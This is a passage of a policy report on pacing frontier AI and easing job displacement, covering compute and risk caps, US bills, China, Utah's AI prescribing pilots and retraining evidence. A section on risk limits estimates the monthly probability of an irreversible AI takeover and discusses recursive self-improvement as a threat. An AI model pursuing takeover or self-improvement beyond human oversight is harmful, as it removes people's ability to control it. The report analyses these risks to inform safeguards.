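The safety share is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that secretly used this share for capability research would pay for all of it while its rivals shared the benefits. However, companies might then keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, making that work less relevant to frontier models. The group would start with a share of about 5% and increase it only if the research proved useful.

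A limit on computing power also weakens as research becomes more efficient. Suppose a rule cuts a company's research computing to a tenth, but better methods let the company get three times as much out of each chip every year. The company would regain its old effective level in about two years. If its total stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, and the rule fixed only the share used for research, it would take about 14 months. These estimates are somewhat too short, because finding better methods takes experiments that the limit would also slow down. But a government that set a fixed percentage and never revised it would still lose most of the effect.

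The AI Futures Project also expects a fixed percentage to delay development mostly while models are still relatively weak, but extra time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. The project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares.

### A limit on risk instead of speed

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work over the coming month leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set maximum. A company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design, even one that was ten times less efficient.

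The group suggests a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in 18 months is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 0.42,

or 42%. This is close to the 40% the group thinks the United States could achieve without China's cooperation, compared with 75% at full speed. The group itself calls the limit "enormously high" and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. There is another problem, too. If pacing stretched the dangerous period from 18 months to 30, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The limit would have to become stricter as the slowdown got longer.

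Nobody can yet estimate such risks anywhere near this precisely, and the group notes that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. The companies would also put heavy pressure on assessors, and a government could abuse the system because bias in a judgement about risk is hard to prove. A rule on computing power is cruder, but it treats all companies alike.

### Licences and the bills in Congress

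A licence can cover either the release of a model or the training that produces it. A regulator can test a finished model before licensing its release, but to license training it has to predict what the model will be able to do. It would probably base that prediction on the planned amount of computing power, which would slowly become a worse guide as training became more efficient.

Three proposals in Congress deal seriously with frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. This comparison is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

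| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
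| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct limits on pace | No | No | Yes |

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

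Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models. Writing this into law could give companies a clearer test to meet. But requiring approval before release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own research, so it would do little to limit recursive self-improvement.

SAFE would let the government's AI testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which could include computing power. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight and so ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would double five times in those 18 months.

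Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than Amodei's essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer line, saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it follows the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

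Passing a federal law to slow AI would be politically difficult. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

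A law would also need people and methods to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that most of what the framework would need to work did not exist yet. OpenAI had been far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

US states may act first. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines several of the tools described here. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research, set minimum safety and security standards, and delay the use of new models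 in research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though he says he would not have done so a year ago for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that risk. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

### Agreement with China

In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took a first step towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the step. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds. Amodei wants broader coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten control over chips.

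The AI Futures Project thinks that without an agreement, the United States could slow down for about a year at most. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because they learn a lot from American models and methods. Weak security shortens the useful lead. If China can steal a model as soon as an American company finishes it, the United States gains very little by racing ahead, and might be further ahead later if it slowed down to improve security.

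The group's more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, starts with an international agreement. This is how it compares with the domestic plan.

| | Domestic plan | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The United States regulates first and then seeks an agreement | International coordination comes before serious domestic regulation |
| Time gained | About a year | Years, perhaps decades |
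| Checking | Auditors inside companies and protection for whistleblowers | More robust checks, including on the hardware itself |
| Published research | Safety research | All AI research |
| If others race ahead | The United States speeds up again | The agreement may collapse |

Plan A gains much more time, but it would be more dangerous if it failed. During a long agreement, countries could stockpile large numbers of chips that they weren't using to develop AI, then start training AI on all of them at once if the agreement collapsed. To deter this, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to each side's computing hardware. Inspectors would also have to find "dark compute", chips kept outside the agreement.

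The domestic plan seems the better place to start, because the US government can begin without anyone else's consent. It would also give auditors practice before a treaty depended on them. But if making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, the domestic plan is useful mainly as a step toward a treaty.

### What could defeat a slowdown

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Once people have downloaded a model, no regulator can recall it or make them wait before using it for research.

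With a three-month gap, a 90-day delay in releasing an American model could let open-weight models catch up with the public American ones. But open-weight developers might also slow if the frontier did, because they can learn from the leaders' models and need enormous computing power to train a frontier model, though running one takes far less. Open weights are therefore a more serious problem for rules meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation than for rules meant to slow the most advanced research.

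Secrecy makes it easier to cheat on almost any of these rules. A company could understate a model's abilities or disguise capability research as something else. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors, whistleblowers and severe penalties would be enough to enforce the rules within the United States. It would like companies to practise now, before a crisis, by being required to devote a small share of their computing to safety. Its members disagree about whether strong pacing should begin today, but all are confident that it should begin once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than lose their AI. They expect that to happen between 2027 and 2030.

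Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and two companies that privately agreed to delay their models would be limiting what customers could buy. A safety motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The law is strict for a good reason, since an agreement to slow a technology can also harm the public. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. It is much safer for companies to ask for a law that binds all of them, and antitrust law allows them to do this together.

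A slowdown can also concentrate power. If a government delays a model's release but lets the developer go on using it, the company and perhaps the government keep exclusive access to its abilities for longer. A nine-month lag on using models for research avoids some of this because the public gets access earlier. Under licensing, officials could also favour companies they like. Basu describes Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, as a "MAGA bogeyman", so officials could easily decide his company's licence for reasons that have little to do with safety. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but slow decisions.

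### Whether workers would get more time

Delaying a model's release is different from slowing the rate at which models improve. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, with the first at month 0 and the fourth at month 12. A three-month review before each release would move the fourth model's release to month 15. Workers would gain three months once, but new models would still arrive every four months. If models improved half as fast, one as capable as the fourth would arrive at month 24, and the delay would grow with each later model.

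| Tool | Slows capability pace? | Slows release? | Extra time for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only if someone acts on their findings | Only if someone acts on their findings | None by themselves |
| Approval before release | Hardly | Yes | About the length of the review |
| Wait before use in AI research | Yes, most when AI speeds up research a lot | Not directly | Little from 14 days, more from nine months |
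| Minimum share of computing for customers | Yes | No | More before future models, perhaps less with current ones |
| Limits on training or capability growth | Yes | Indirectly | Depends on how strict the limits are |
| International agreement | Yes, for longest | Depends on its terms | Possibly years |

The rule on computing for customers could hurt some workers in the short run, because AI companies would have more capacity to run their existing models for customers and would probably cut prices. A customer-service worker whose job was already at risk from those models might lose it sooner, although an accountant whose job was safe from them would gain time.

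The AI Futures Project expects that the United States, acting alone, could delay frontier AI development by a year at most. That might be enough time to pass emergency income support or expand a training programme, but it is too short for most people to qualify in a new profession. An international agreement could create a long enough delay for them to do so. Even then, people whose employers are already replacing staff with today's models would need help from other policies.

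## How adoption can be staged and workers helped to adjust

Most countries have no frontier AI company, so they have little say over how fast AI capabilities advance. They can still decide whether AI may prescribe medicine, how much warning employers must give before replacing staff, and how much income people keep while they look for other work. Unlike limits on frontier training, these rules also apply to models already on sale. But they would do little about recursive self-improvement, which does not depend on adoption.

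### Taxing automation

The temporary tax that Lehr and Restrepo recommend would work only if a tax office could tell which spending counts as automation. That is fairly easy for a factory robot. It is harder for an AI subscription, which one law firm might use to replace its junior lawyers and another to take on more clients. Taxing all spending on AI would avoid having to make this distinction, but it would penalise the second firm too.

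A government could instead change taxes it already collects. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose an employee would do a job for $50,000 and software would do it for $55,000. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the employee costs the firm $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the firm automates the job even though the employee was cheaper before tax. Taxing both at the same rate would remove that incentive, and nobody would have to define automation. South Korea took a small step in this direction in 2017, when it reduced a tax credit for firms that buy automation equipment. However, equal taxes would not protect the employee if the software cost only $5,000.

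### Advance notice and reporting

People who know that a layoff is coming can look for another job while they are still being paid. In *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) found that longer notice in Sweden led to shorter periods without work and better pay in the next job.

American states have so far done more to find out why people lose their jobs than to give them more time. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law keeps the notice period at 60 days and does not change the penalties, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the law firm Littler. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now have disclosure rules of this kind.

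Employers may not tell the truth about whether AI caused a layoff. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) doubts that they will admit it, and New York's experience supports that doubt. The state added a box about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and in almost a year none of the about 160 companies that filed notices ticked it. Some employers are instead tempted to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause, because this can make a struggling company look modern to investors.

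The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. They made up 21% of all the cuts it recorded in those months of 2026. Giella quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer products makers and insurers are now among those citing AI. But the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 1% of the about 16 million layoffs and dismissals US employers make in 11 months.

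The larger gap in these laws is that they cover layoffs but not reduced hiring, which seems to have done most of the damage so far. Two bills would help fill that gap. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, labour leaders were urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Senators from both parties announced a bill in November 2025 that would require listed companies and federal agencies to report AI-related hiring, unfilled posts and retraining as well as layoffs, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025).

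### Licences and Utah's acne prescriptions

Laws that let only licensed people do certain work already slow the adoption of AI in medicine and law. They cannot protect most office workers, because only about a fifth of American workers need a licence, and programmers, clerks and marketing staff generally do not. Licensing also raises prices and can keep out AI that would do the job well, so a complete ban on AI in licensed work could make patients wait longer than necessary.

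Utah is trying something in between. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for a single product from one company for up to 12 months if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Adult patients scan their faces with a phone, answer questions and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The AI can prescribe only approved creams and gels, and it must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a physician.

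| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before it goes out | 200 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One checks each prescription afterwards | 100 |
| 3 | Everyone after that | One checks a 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect | 10 or more |

Sources differ on the last stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a monthly sample of at least 10%.

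ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to the next stage only if the AI agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and causes no serious harm, and the state approves the move in writing. A serious failure sends the system back to full physician review. Patients can still sue, and a licensed physician's name is on every prescription.

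These tests are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Checking a sample of prescriptions later would not help much. If five of a month's prescriptions were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time, and the mistakes would then go unnoticed unless somebody reported a problem. Missing them may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes do little damage, but not for a blood thinner. The office therefore asks for stronger evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm.

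An earlier Utah pilot shows how staging can bring regulators into conflict with a profession. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal and the board has only an advisory role (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). The same month, Bressman (2026) called the approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

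The state later tightened the pilot. It removed two drugs and now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

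Staging also takes people's time. Utah has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals, and is considering a "digital residency" in which an AI would train under supervision as a young doctor does (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). If each proposal needs months of review, the number of reviewers will limit how fast AI spreads through the state's clinics. In practice, this is how adoption is kept to a pace people can adjust to, although officials will be under pressure to shorten the reviews.

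Utah's conditions all concern patients rather than jobs, which makes sense for dermatology, where patients often wait a long time for an appointment. A government that wanted to protect workers could add an employment condition, such as letting a tax office automate its next department only once most of the previous department's staff had found comparable work. This would be easiest where the government is the employer.

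### Two papers a month

arXiv, the free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, rations volume instead. From 1 October 2026 each person may submit at most two papers a month. Submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two more to reach 40,363. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

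Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)). They had been growing by about 3% a month, which would have brought them to roughly 41,500. The cap therefore had no visible effect in its first month, though submissions might have been higher without it.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that colleagues can get around the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors. Even without that loophole, a cap would not keep submissions down for long. If it cut them by 10% and growth then continued at 3% a month, they would return to their old level in less than four months. Most of the growth could come from people who never reach the limit, such as a scientist who used to write one paper a year and now writes four.

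Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. That is fair, but without the cap everyone would probably have faced longer delays. A better objection is that the cap treats a brilliant third paper the same as a worthless one. Utah's pilot, by contrast, lets AI do more once it has done well. arXiv could similarly set a higher cap for researchers whose earlier papers proved sound, though this would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

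### What helps people who lose their jobs

Economists have tested many ways of helping displaced workers, mostly before AI could do office work. In *What Works?* (2018), Card, Kluve and Weber combined more than 200 evaluations from around the world. Training raised the chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year after it ended and by almost 7 points later. Help with job search raised it by only 1 or 2 points in both periods.

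American results are more mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the main federal programmes. One-to-one help from a counsellor raised earnings over 30 months by 7% to 20%, depending on the data source, but paying for training as well made no detectable difference. Programmes that train people for industries with known vacancies do better, raising earnings by 12% to 34% in the trials reviewed in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022). However, these programmes select applicants who seem likely to succeed, which a government that has to help everyone could not do.

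Even good training rarely makes up for the pay workers lose when a long-held job ends. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less years later. In a later study, they found that a year at a community college raised displaced workers' pay by about 9% for men and 13% for women. If a worker's pay had fallen from $60,000 to $45,000, that year would bring it back to about $49,000 for a man or $51,000 for a woman.

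Job-search help can also come at the expense of other jobseekers, which matters a lot if AI reduces the number of openings. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues varied how many young, educated jobseekers got intensive help across 235 areas of France. Those who got it found stable jobs sooner, but partly by taking them from other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce, and the advantage soon faded. Coaching graduates when there are too few junior posts could likewise change who gets hired without increasing the number hired.

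Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a worse-paid job. An American scheme for workers displaced by trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just over 50 with people just under 50 and found that eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. A Canadian trial in the 1990s found much smaller effects, so the American result may overstate the benefit for other groups.

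Cash is most useful for keeping people out of hardship, but it does not reliably get them into work. In a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group and did not end up in noticeably better jobs. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work, and the recipients worked about six days more in a year than other unemployed people. These results don't suggest that people stop working when they get a modest income, but neither trial took place where jobs were disappearing quickly.

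### What Amodei proposed in June

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes three groups of economic measures. He wants governments to track job losses from AI much more closely, because they have data that companies lack. To slow the losses, he suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and better matching of workers to vacancies. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would add long-term support, such as investment accounts for everyone or a universal basic income paid for by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains.

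He admits that some of these measures would be inefficient, but thinks productivity gains would cover the cost. That is plausible for temporary help. McKinsey estimates that 11 million Americans may have to change jobs over the next decade. Paying each of them $1,000 a month for two years would cost $264 billion, or about $26 billion a year over the decade. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy. A basic income on that scale would require the very rapid growth that Amodei expects, and the growth would have to come before job losses became widespread.

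The evidence favours wage insurance over the training grants, unless the grants go to programmes tied to real vacancies. But wage insurance and retention incentives help people who already have a job, and the Americans hurt most so far are young people who weren't hired and so have no previous salary to insure. Subsidies for employers who take on beginners would help them more. In Card, Kluve and Weber's review, subsidies to private employers did about as well as training in the second year.

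### Las Vegas, Singapore and Beijing

Unions have tried to use contracts to make automation slower or more expensive. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a member's job. That year Hollywood's writers also won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. A contract can suit a particular workplace much better than a national law can, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

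Singapore's government encourages firms to adopt AI and pays to help workers adjust. Citizens aged 40 and over get S$4,000 for courses, and those who study full-time can receive up to S$3,000 a month. People on low and middle incomes who lose their jobs can get up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. The plan depends on there being better jobs to train for, as there have been in Singapore for decades.

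China is also speeding up adoption, but it makes employers more responsible for the workers affected. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. It also told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. That December the city of Beijing publicised the case of a map-data collector who was dismissed after the employer switched to AI. Chinese law lets a company end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. The company should have tried to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

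Such a rule protects people who already have jobs but may make it harder for others to get one. An employer who cannot easily replace staff with AI later has a reason to hire fewer people now.

### Where these policies can fail

Employers face much the same prisoner's dilemma as AI companies. An accounting firm that automates slowly for its workers' sake may lose clients to a cheaper rival and end up laying off more people than if it had automated faster. Anna Tavis of New York University says that for a company to freeze AI alone "is basically surrender", and that only a government can regulate everyone at once (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*).

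A national government cannot regulate everyone either. If Ohio's insurers had to pay a tax for each claims handler they replaced, they could send the claims to a company abroad that handles them with AI. The workers would still lose their jobs, and Ohio would collect no tax. Rules are harder to avoid when the service has to be provided where the customer is, as with a prescription for someone in Utah, so adoption controls will probably protect nurses and teachers more than programmers or accountants.

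Retraining can fail if AI takes over the new job before the worker has recovered the cost of the course. Suppose a course costs a worker $20,000 in fees and lost pay, then raises their salary by $5,000 a year, so it pays for itself in four years. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI eliminates the new job, the job lasts ten years on average and the course is a good investment. If the chance is 30%, the job lasts a little over three years on average, and the worker can expect to lose money. Nobody yet knows which figure is right for a paralegal or a radiographer, and the workers paying for the course are the least able to guess. Governments could take over that risk by refunding the cost to anyone whose new occupation shrinks within five years, which would also give officials a reason to choose carefully which courses they promote.
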